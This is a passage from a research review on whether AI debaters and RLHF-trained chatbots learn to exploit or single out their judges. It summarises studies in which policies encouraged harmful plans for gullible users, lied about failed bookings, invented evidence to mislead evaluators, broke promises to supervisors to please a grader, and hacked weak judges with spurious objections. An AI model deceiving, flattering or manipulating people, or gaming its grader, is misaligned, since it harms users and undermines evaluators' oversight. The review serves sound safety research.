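where *z* estimates how far the policy has drifted overall and β, here 0.1, sets how quickly the curve flattens. Answers with a thumbs up become more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely, but the push weakens once an answer's probability has already moved a long way. The researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

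KTO has no term for the rater. But ρ depends on the prompt, so if the prompt describes the user, training can make an answer more likely after one kind of description and less likely after another.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging addictions and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It found these replies through random sampling alone, even though the starting model's safety training discouraged them.

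### Two users in a hundred

Most people in therapy would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom, called "gameable" users, gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful plans. Each conversation opened with a profile of the user, presented as the chatbot's memory, which listed age, job, history and character traits. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied independence. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the other users.

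The researchers also gave a trained policy pairs of user profiles that differed only in character traits. In one pair, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When the profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the policy told him to take it. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the policy planned to remind him of the consequences and help him find alternatives. The policy came from a run with 10 percent gameable users, and the researchers chose this pair as an illustration. Still, because only the traits changed, the example shows that the policy responded to the description of the user and not just to the problem.

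The way the researchers selected examples may help explain how such a small minority of users had such an effect. The published algorithm ranks all the conversations in a round together. If gameable users made up 2 percent of users and gave the most extreme ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the top sixteenth if those ratings were all high, or about a sixth of both the top and the bottom sixteenth if they were split evenly between high and low. A debate verdict is only a win or a loss, so judges with strong reactions would not gain extra weight in this way.

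Two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often failed to reveal the change, giving similar scores before and after training even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. This is unsurprising, because a quiz question followed by "I think the answer is..." does not show that the user is gameable, so the test measures how the policy treats an unidentified person.

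Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each update. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy began talking users out of booking instead.

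### Which cues were enough

Because calling someone gullible almost tells the policy what to do, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favorite color. Gameable users owned things like a lucky red armband, and the others owned things like a blue stress ball. The policy learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so it tried harmful replies less often.

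The color result is relevant to judges because nothing about red suggests that a user wants bad advice, so the policy had to learn the connection from ratings alone. A debater would have to learn in the same way that judges who write in a certain style also like technical vocabulary.

In another version, the two kinds of user opened with identical messages and no profile distinguished them, so the policy could identify a user's type only from later messages. It gave harmful advice in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. The earlier proof implies that its first replies had the same distribution for both groups, so the gap must have come from what the users wrote next.

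If harmful advice counts as a prediction that the user is gameable, the policy's predictions were correct 77.5 percent of the time. In the two-camp example, a cue with that accuracy would raise a debater's win rate from 55 to 60.5 percent.

The researchers point out that the result would probably look different with few gameable users. Suppose 2 percent of users were gameable, and the policy saw a cue in conversations with 75 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. Only 7 percent of the users who gave the cue would be gameable. Harmful advice would then increase the policy's expected reward only if it gained about 13 times as much from a gameable user as it lost with another. A weak cue can therefore be enough for a policy to target gameable judges when they make up half the pool, but not when they are one in fifty. The original experiment succeeded with 2 percent because its profiles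 described the users so plainly.

### Types of user, not individuals

These experiments show that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeting without an identity label. They do not show a policy learning one person's taste, because the policy never met the same user repeatedly. Every conversation had a different opening, except where the two types of user deliberately shared one. The policy learned to distinguish these two types, each with thousands of members. The results confirm the earlier prediction that a policy can target recognizable groups even if no judge ever returns, but they leave open what effect repeated ratings from the same pool of judges would add.

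The users of each type were also unusually uniform, because a language model rated replies with one set of instructions for gameable users and another for ordinary ones. Real judges differ by degrees, and the annotation records showed that they sometimes contradict themselves, so their preferences would be harder to learn.

Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behavior increased when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Those results don't show whether the larger models reserved the behavior for a minority.

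### Labelers are normally invisible, but some judges are not

Williams and colleagues limit what their results imply for paid labelers. In ordinary RLHF, a policy usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it cannot exploit one labeler's idiosyncrasies, only weaknesses that raise its reward on average across all labelers. They say the exception is a labeler who converses with the model before rating it, as Anthropic's labelers did when they produced HH-RLHF. The conversation reveals information about the labeler that the policy can use.

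Whether a debate judge falls under this exception depends on what the judge does. Three conditions matter, and the experiment with identical openings met all of them: the policy read the user's words before it finished replying, those words reflected the trait that determined the rating, and the same user's rating became the reward.

A judge who reads silently and then votes does not meet the first condition. The debater sees only the question and the opponent's statements, and neither depends on who is judging if developers assign judges at random. The debater therefore has no more information about the judge than a policy has about an ordinary labeler, unless the developers give debaters notes on earlier verdicts. Those notes would serve the same purpose as the profiles in the therapy experiment.

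A judge who asks a question halfway through a debate meets the first condition, and also meets the third if their verdict is used directly as the debaters' reward. A reward model could take the judge's place only if it took the judge's question as input and had learned how people who ask such questions tend to vote. A judge who also writes the debate topic gives the debaters a cue before the debate starts.

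The second condition is less certain. A person who asks a therapist for permission to gamble has revealed exactly which reply would earn a high rating, but a judge who asks for the source of a statistic may only have noticed a gap that any careful reader would. The annotation evidence suggests that a few short comments can be enough to identify their writer, but not that they predict which arguments the writer will find persuasive.

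Nobody in the therapy experiment argued against the chatbot, whereas a debater faces an opponent. Having an opponent deters false statements more than it deters appeals to a judge's taste.

A judge who takes part in a debate therefore falls under the exception, in that the policy receives information it could use. It is unclear how much the policy would gain, since the one in the experiment had to separate two sharply different types of users and still misclassified many of them.

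### When the policy cannot see what evaluators want

Training on mixed evaluators does not always produce targeting. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a supportive chatbot in conversations with simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, while others wanted, for example, help reflecting on a problem. The researchers varied the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 percent and hid each user's goal from the policy.

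The trained policies were tested on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34 percent of the posters judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. Policies trained without validation-seekers stayed at 34 to 36 percent, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by about 3 points.

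The policies became more lenient with everyone. When posters asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, the share of at-fault posters it endorsed still rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 when they made no request. Both figures are averages over runs with about 25 and 50 percent validation-seekers.

To find out whether the policies had lost the ability to recognize fault, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal-detection theory. Let *H* be the share of blameless posters whom the policy endorses, *F* the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses, and *z* the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

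$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The first measure, *d*′, is larger when the policy treats blameless and at-fault posters more differently. The second, *c*, is lower when it endorses people more readily. The original model endorsed 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of at-fault ones, so *d*′ was about 0.69 and *c* about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered *c* by 0.46 and raised *d*′ slightly, by 0.12, so the policy endorsed both groups more readily while still distinguishing between them. Applied to the original model, those changes would mean endorsing about 79 percent of blameless posters and 49 percent of at-fault ones.

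This is close to what the theory of hidden context predicts for a policy that cannot tell evaluators apart.

When the researchers stated each user's goal in words, the same training with the same mixture of users taught the policy to treat people differently according to their goals. Without those statements, it had become lenient in general. The policy now endorsed at least 96 percent of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points depending on the run.

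Two details complicate the comparison with Williams and colleagues. First, the policy that could not see users' goals could in principle have learned during the conversation who wanted validation. The opening message gave only a weak hint, from which a classifier that gave equal weight to both kinds of user identified the goal correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Second, endorsement also rose during training among users who wanted reflection or analysis, from 71 to 92 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the policy rarely tried challenging these users, so it seldom discovered that doing so might earn a higher reward. Similarly, a debater that always used technical prose could not learn that some judges prefer plain prose.

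Second, an arbitrary tag that marked the user's type did not lead to targeting, whereas favorite colors did in the earlier experiment. The tag result comes from a single run that settled into an unusual pattern of reward, and the two experiments used different training methods and mixtures of users, so it is unclear whether a policy readily learns to use a meaningless code for each judge. The annotation experiments, in which small models failed to benefit from a labeler's code, also suggest that it may not.

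In another variation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater was not given the users' goals, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points as the share of validation-seekers went from zero to 50 percent. Under the original reward, it rose by 17 points. The rater had access to the users' replies, and its scores correlated strongly with their emotional reactions. An automatic judge of debates that reads a human judge's comments could similarly pass on that person's preferences.

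The effect was less consistent outside these controlled runs. Zhang and colleagues predicted in advance that two released chatbots trained for empathy would endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty more than the models they were built on did, but only one did. Five of the six released models they could use showed the increase, but these models differ from their starting points in many ways besides the mix of users.

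### People misled without being singled out

All the evaluators so far were simulated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether RLHF makes a policy's wrong answers more convincing. One task involved long reading passages and the other involved programming.

In the reading task, the policy chose one of two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests for it. For each task, Wen and colleagues showed evaluators outputs for 250 questions from the policy before and after RLHF, without revealing which version produced them. They paid evaluators more for correct decisions.

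These evaluators did not supply the training rewards. For the reading task, the rewards came from two reward models, one trained on other people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
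|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved, so most of the increase in approval was undeserved. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. In the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The policies misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers instead.

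This is evidence about evaluators in general. The policy received a question but no description of the person who would check its answer, so it had no basis for treating evaluators differently. The people it misled in the reading task were also held-out judges who had played no part in its training. If the policy had mainly learned the personal tastes of the people behind its reward model, those habits should have been less effective on the held-out judges. Most of these judges made more errors, which suggests that the policy had exploited a shared bias, such as trusting an argument that quotes statistics.

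The programming evaluators were slightly less independent, because Wen and colleagues had first watched the students work, noticed that they relied on a few simple tests, and designed the reward to match. This fitted the training to a strategy common among the students, but not to any one of them.

If the work was divided evenly and one person judged each output, each reading evaluator judged only about 14 outputs for a given reward model. With so few judgments, some people's error rates would fall by chance even if the policy misled them all equally, so the last column does not show that some people were immune.

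The training itself is also open to serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. (Carroll is also a lead researcher on the experiments with gameable users.) When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. If they are right, the trained policies still misled their evaluators, but properly run RLHF might not have produced such policies. The numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence about how often standard training has this effect.

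### A larger model that follows its grader

A more capable policy might use what it knows about a grader, the person or program that scores its work, instead of learning everything from rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

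The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, made two copies of a version of the model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Any difference in behavior between the copies had to come from the documents.

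A copy of a late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if they implied that it rewarded honesty. The gap was much smaller for an early version, which had rates of 40 and 24 percent. The late version's normal rate was close to 87 percent, so the documents changed its behavior mostly when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty.

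Similar tests used preferences closer to one person's taste, such as whether the grader likes double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more as training progressed, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When no grader was involved, beliefs about what users or developers wanted changed little.

Reinforcement learning made a large model more responsive to what it believed its grader rewarded, even when the preference was arbitrary, something the experiments with small models could not show. A debater with this tendency might need fewer verdicts to adapt to a judge if it already had information about that judge's preferences. But this is conjecture, because Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs and described a single grader, so the model did not have to work out what different people rewarded or recognize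 which of them was present.

### Real users in live products

Companies have trained models on reactions from far more people than a laboratory study could recruit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "Love" reaction. The developers randomly assigned users to a baseline chatbot or to one of two versions trained with different weights on this reward. More weight produced more Love reactions and a more cheerful tone. The version with the higher weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

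*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on another product, suggests a possible reason. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you and good night, so a reward model trained on those reactions could learn to favor farewells. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so reward models could predict approval by recognizing the activity instead of assessing the answer. The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

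In debate, one judge might likewise be more lenient than another, whatever the argument. A reward model could learn to recognize the lenient judge's questions and predict higher scores after them. This alone would not teach a debater which arguments that judge prefers, because every argument in the same debate would get the same bonus.

OpenAI encountered a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of its main reward.

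These cases involve real people, but they concern what users rewarded on average. The number of Love reactions, for example, would rise whether a chatbot pleased everyone a little more or had learned to recognize a minority of users and please them much more.

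## Debate experiments: what debaters have learned about their judges so far

Recent experiments that train debaters use a single language model as the judge. The debater therefore doesn't need to identify which judge it faces, and fitting the pool is the same as targeting that judge. The judge's idiosyncrasies also affect the policy in full, because there are no other judges to average them out. In the earlier example of length preferences, the typical offset was 0.16 points with ten judges, but it is 0.5 with one. With τ at 0.1, a policy that began by writing long and short answers equally often would end up giving that judge the preferred length more than 99 percent of the time.

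These experiments can show how well debaters learn a judge's weaknesses from verdicts alone. To target a judge, a debater must also tell judges apart, which these experiments do not require.

### Training against one fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ones.) The trained model played both "Alice", who solved the problem, and "Bob", who criticized her solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged. After each debate, it voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share *r* of votes in her favor, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. By the earlier variance formula, repeated votes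 from one judge average out random error but not the judge's idiosyncrasy.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model without a critic, so the judge saw only the solution. In another run, they based the rewards on an answer key. For the other models, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the answer key. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. The 2-point advantage is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstate its certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent. As training went on, accuracy declined without a critic but stayed near its peak with debate. This difference matters more than the one at the peak, because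 a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{a - ps}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,s(1-s)}}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *s* is the share that the judge accepts, and *a* is the share that are both correct and accepted. The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 68 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 69 to 89 percent, but the MCC falls to 0.40.

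In training without a critic, rewards rose while reliability fell. Well before training ended, nearly every solution contained text meant to influence the verdict rather than solve the problem. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the MCC took much longer to fall.

### The critic's taste for length

That success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias toward long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. The researchers think that debate training with current models leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them.

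Bob's instructions did not mention that the judge favored length. He learned to write long critiques because they won, and a debater facing ten judges would likewise have to learn each one's taste from wins and losses. The result also supports the earlier worry that an opponent protects better against false statements than against a judge's tastes. A long critique may contain nothing false for Alice to refute, and in these debates she could not reply anyway.

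A word limit works against a bias that researchers have noticed and can measure, but Bob still found others. Limited to 150 words, he used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weakened judge, which could not reason privately before its verdict and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied heavily on false claims about Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, but her rebuttals also became more emphatic and accusatory.

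Instructions to behave honestly had little lasting effect. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. At first Bob often conceded, but by the end of training he rarely did, and he behaved the same way under both prompts. When Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, because wrong answers lost. But when Bob's prompt told him to mislead the weakened judge, he went on inventing errors, because the judge kept accepting them. Training seems to undo an instruction only when following it lowers the debater's reward. Telling debaters to ignore who is judging would therefore offer little protection if adapting to the judge won more debates.

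Policies that learned from the judge earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on the training problems, whereas the policy that learned from the answer key had a much larger gap between the two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less from question to question than the mathematics does. A policy can therefore overfit to a judge and still score well on new questions, as long as the same judge scores them.

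### A similar experiment in which the critic won

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a different outcome. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

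Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The policy in the Wells experiment, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, could solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the policy by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy in the Kenton experiment needed no such limit because it still had much to learn in both roles.

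Difficulty could matter because a critic can win honestly only when the solution contains an error. If the solver is right 95 percent of the time, the critic has a real error to find in one debate out of 20 and can win the rest only by misleading the judge. But this can't be the whole explanation. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained was right about 75 percent of the time at its peak, so its critic also had no error to find in about three debates out of four.

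Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and adjusted all of the policy's weights, and neither group varied these factors one at a time. The explanation comes from one of the two groups. The results may be more similar than they look, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge until they limited its words. In both experiments, the critic learned its judge's weaknesses from verdicts alone.

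Earlier work on debate training mostly used reading-comprehension questions, in a setup described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters in this setup and assigned them the wrong answer to defend half the time. They presented their result as the first to show that such training makes judges more accurate. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant improvement.

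In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) strengthened their debaters by choosing among 16 candidate arguments rather than training them. Both people and language models judged the debates, and the people were more accurate. In one version, the judge could ask clarifying questions after each round, which would give a debater a cue about who was judging. But choosing among candidates does not change the model's weights, so the debaters could not learn from past verdicts how to win later debates.

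### Whether a stronger judge is enough

If debaters exploit a weak judge, a developer might use a better one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested how much this helps, using small models and no debate. Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school word problems. A judge read each solution without seeing the reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

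Wang set a threshold for each judge that accepted 80 percent of correct answers, then measured how many wrong answers passed it later. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which was right 33 percent of the time before training. The second column shows how often the judge initially scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher, at start | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
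|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers at the end, but size didn't reliably predict this across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47, 76 and 89 percent of wrong answers. Even the best judge became much easier to fool, and the policy did not become more accurate. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge that Wang tested, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Training on the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced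 no clear gain for the smaller one, so the judges were not the only reason the smaller policy failed to improve.

Wang also examined whether how fast hacking develops depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. Wang compared the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's advantage over the policy was greater in the first pair, so if the gap determined the speed, hacking should have come no sooner there. Instead, the policy in that pair reached the main threshold for hacking about 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison also favored the judge's own ability, but Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

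The result leaves open what happens when the policy is far more capable than its judge, the case debate's proponents care most about. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Kenton and colleagues found that hacking came sooner when they weakened their judge, but weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the policy, so either could explain the finding.

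A judge may also need a minimum level of ability for debate to help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate outperformed consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Their debaters did not learn from the verdicts, and their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not address the value of debate for training.

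### When another judge scores the same answers

Testing a policy on a held-out judge can show whether it exploited the training judge's idiosyncrasies or a bias that judges share. Kenton and colleagues scored their debaters only with the training judge and the answer key, so their experiment does not show how persuasive Bob would have been to other judges. The available tests with held-out judges used policies that answered questions without an opponent.

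Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and had the Llama judge with 3 billion parameters score them. The measure was the fooled fraction:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where *F*₀ is the share of ordinary wrong answers that a judge accepts before training and *F* is the share it accepts of the answers under test. A value of 0 means that the new answers are no more convincing than the old ones, and 1 means that the judge accepts all of them.

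The Llama judge accepted answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge about as often as ordinary wrong answers when they came from the smaller policy (a fooled fraction of 0.05), and less often when they came from the larger one (−0.18). Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges gave values between 0.07 and 0.36, so some of those exploits transferred. The weakest judge eventually accepted nearly every wrong answer, which may explain the difference, because the policy had no need to make its answers convincing to a more careful judge. A stronger judge rejects clumsy errors, so the wrong answers it accepts may be more likely to look right to other judges too. Part of the transfer from the strongest judge is spurious, though, because Wang's answer checker had misread some correct answers as wrong.

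Other experiments found more transfer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained against their own verdicts, and according to Wang, the resulting errors transferred across families of judges. Wang also reports that in work by Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) on tasks without checkable answers, policies trained with judges that reason before deciding did well under a separate "gold" judge, partly by producing adversarial outputs. A high score from a judge not used in training therefore doesn't prove quality, since both judges may have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues' reading policies likewise misled people who had taken no part in the training.

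A debater has a reason to tell judges apart only if an exploit fails or backfires with some of them. Wang's results suggest that policies find both exploits that transfer between judges and exploits that don't, in proportions that vary with the judge. However, these results come from two very small policies and one held-out judge, so they are a poor guide to the proportions for capable debaters.

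### Human judges and biasing styles

People may not share the weaknesses of model judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style can sway human verdicts when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal.

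The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. The anchoring style was meant to make early information dominate the judge's view. The others used logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. The researchers rewrote the side accusing the culprit in some dialogues and the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, so they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Including the four original debates, this produced 68 dialogues.

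Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. The researchers fitted the model

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{side A wins}) = \alpha + \beta X$$

where *X* is 1 if side A used the style, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. On average, a style shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59 percent by using such a style, and about 41 percent if its opponent used one.

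The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant by itself, and the study found no evidence that the styles differed in strength. The stated interval also reflects differences among people more than among cases, because each person read about one of only four stories.

Scripted instructions produced these styles, so the study does not show that debaters would discover them in training. It does indirectly test whether what sways model judges also sways people. Before the human study, the researchers showed every rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side using the style and none moved away. The debates they kept also swayed people. This is consistent with models and people sharing weaknesses, but the researchers did not test any rejected debates on people,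 so we can't tell how much the selection contributed.

The average shift of 8.6 points could hide large differences between individuals, but each person judged only once, so the study can't measure how susceptible any one person is. The results do hint that people differ. About 30 percent of those who saw a rewritten debate later identified which side had used the style. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But they answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

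If the difference is real, a debater that could recognize the observant judges would gain very little. Suppose plain arguments win half the time before all judges. Using the style before everyone would win 0.7 × 63 + 0.3 × 48, or 58.5 percent of debates. Using it only before the less observant judges would win 0.7 × 63 + 0.3 × 50, or 59.1 percent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the bias that most people share, and recognizing the observant judges adds only about half a percentage point. Targeting would help more if some judges strongly disliked the style, as in the example of the two camps.

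The study also reports that people were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This difference appears larger than the effect of any of the styles, but speaking order may not explain all of it, because the order was fixed within each story. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and one pair of stories may have been harder.

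### Human judges and prior beliefs

A judge's beliefs about the subject may influence the verdict even more than style does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on ten scientific and technological topics. They first recorded whether each person held a true or a false general belief about the topic, and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in the two groups. A person might wrongly think, for example, that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed.

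In the main debate experiment, people first chose which of two statements was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. These figures are based on about 90 of the 507 people, because the rest took part in other experiments. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

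The debaters never learned what their judges believed, so they could not adapt to it. The result is encouraging for debates judged by ordinary people, but it is not evidence about debaters who have trained on those people's verdicts and know their misconceptions.

Such a debater could use what it knew in two ways. If the rules assign it a side, it can choose the arguments that matter most to that judge. In the earlier model, a judge's final log-odds are a starting point plus the strength of the evidence. Suppose half the judges start at −1 toward a true claim (the doubters) and half at +1 (the believers), and a tight word limit leaves the debater room for only one of two arguments for the claim. Correcting a misconception adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the doubters, who hold it, and nothing to those of the believers. Presenting a new piece of evidence adds 0.7 to every judge's log-odds. The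 table shows how often the debater would win if each judge chose the claim with the probability that judge finally assigned to it.

| Argument | Before doubters | Before believers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct the misconception | 62% | 73% | 68% |
| Always give the new evidence | 43% | 85% | 64% |
| Choose according to the judge | 62% | 85% | 73% |

A debater who knows what the judge believes gains about 6 points over the better fixed strategy. In this example, that knowledge also helps judges reach the truth, since a good teacher would make the same choice. But a debater assigned to the false side could use it to reinforce a misconception.

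The second use is more worrying and arises when debaters can choose their own answers, as in the original proposal. A debater can then take whichever side the judge already favors. Experiments by Carro and colleagues illustrate how much this could help. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, to start from either a true or a false general belief. After reading a debate, it chose the true statement 93 percent of the time if it started from the true belief, and 8 percent of the time if it started from the false one. A debater that always defended the truth would win about 51 percent of debates before an equal mixture of these judges. One that knew the judge's belief and defended the matching statement would win about 93 percent.

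That is close to an upper limit, because the model's instructions specified its beliefs, and other models' answers changed more readily. Given a false starting belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement 4 percent of the time before debate and 20 percent afterward. People were also easier to correct. A debater generally gains more from detecting a judge's beliefs when the judge holds them firmly through the debate.

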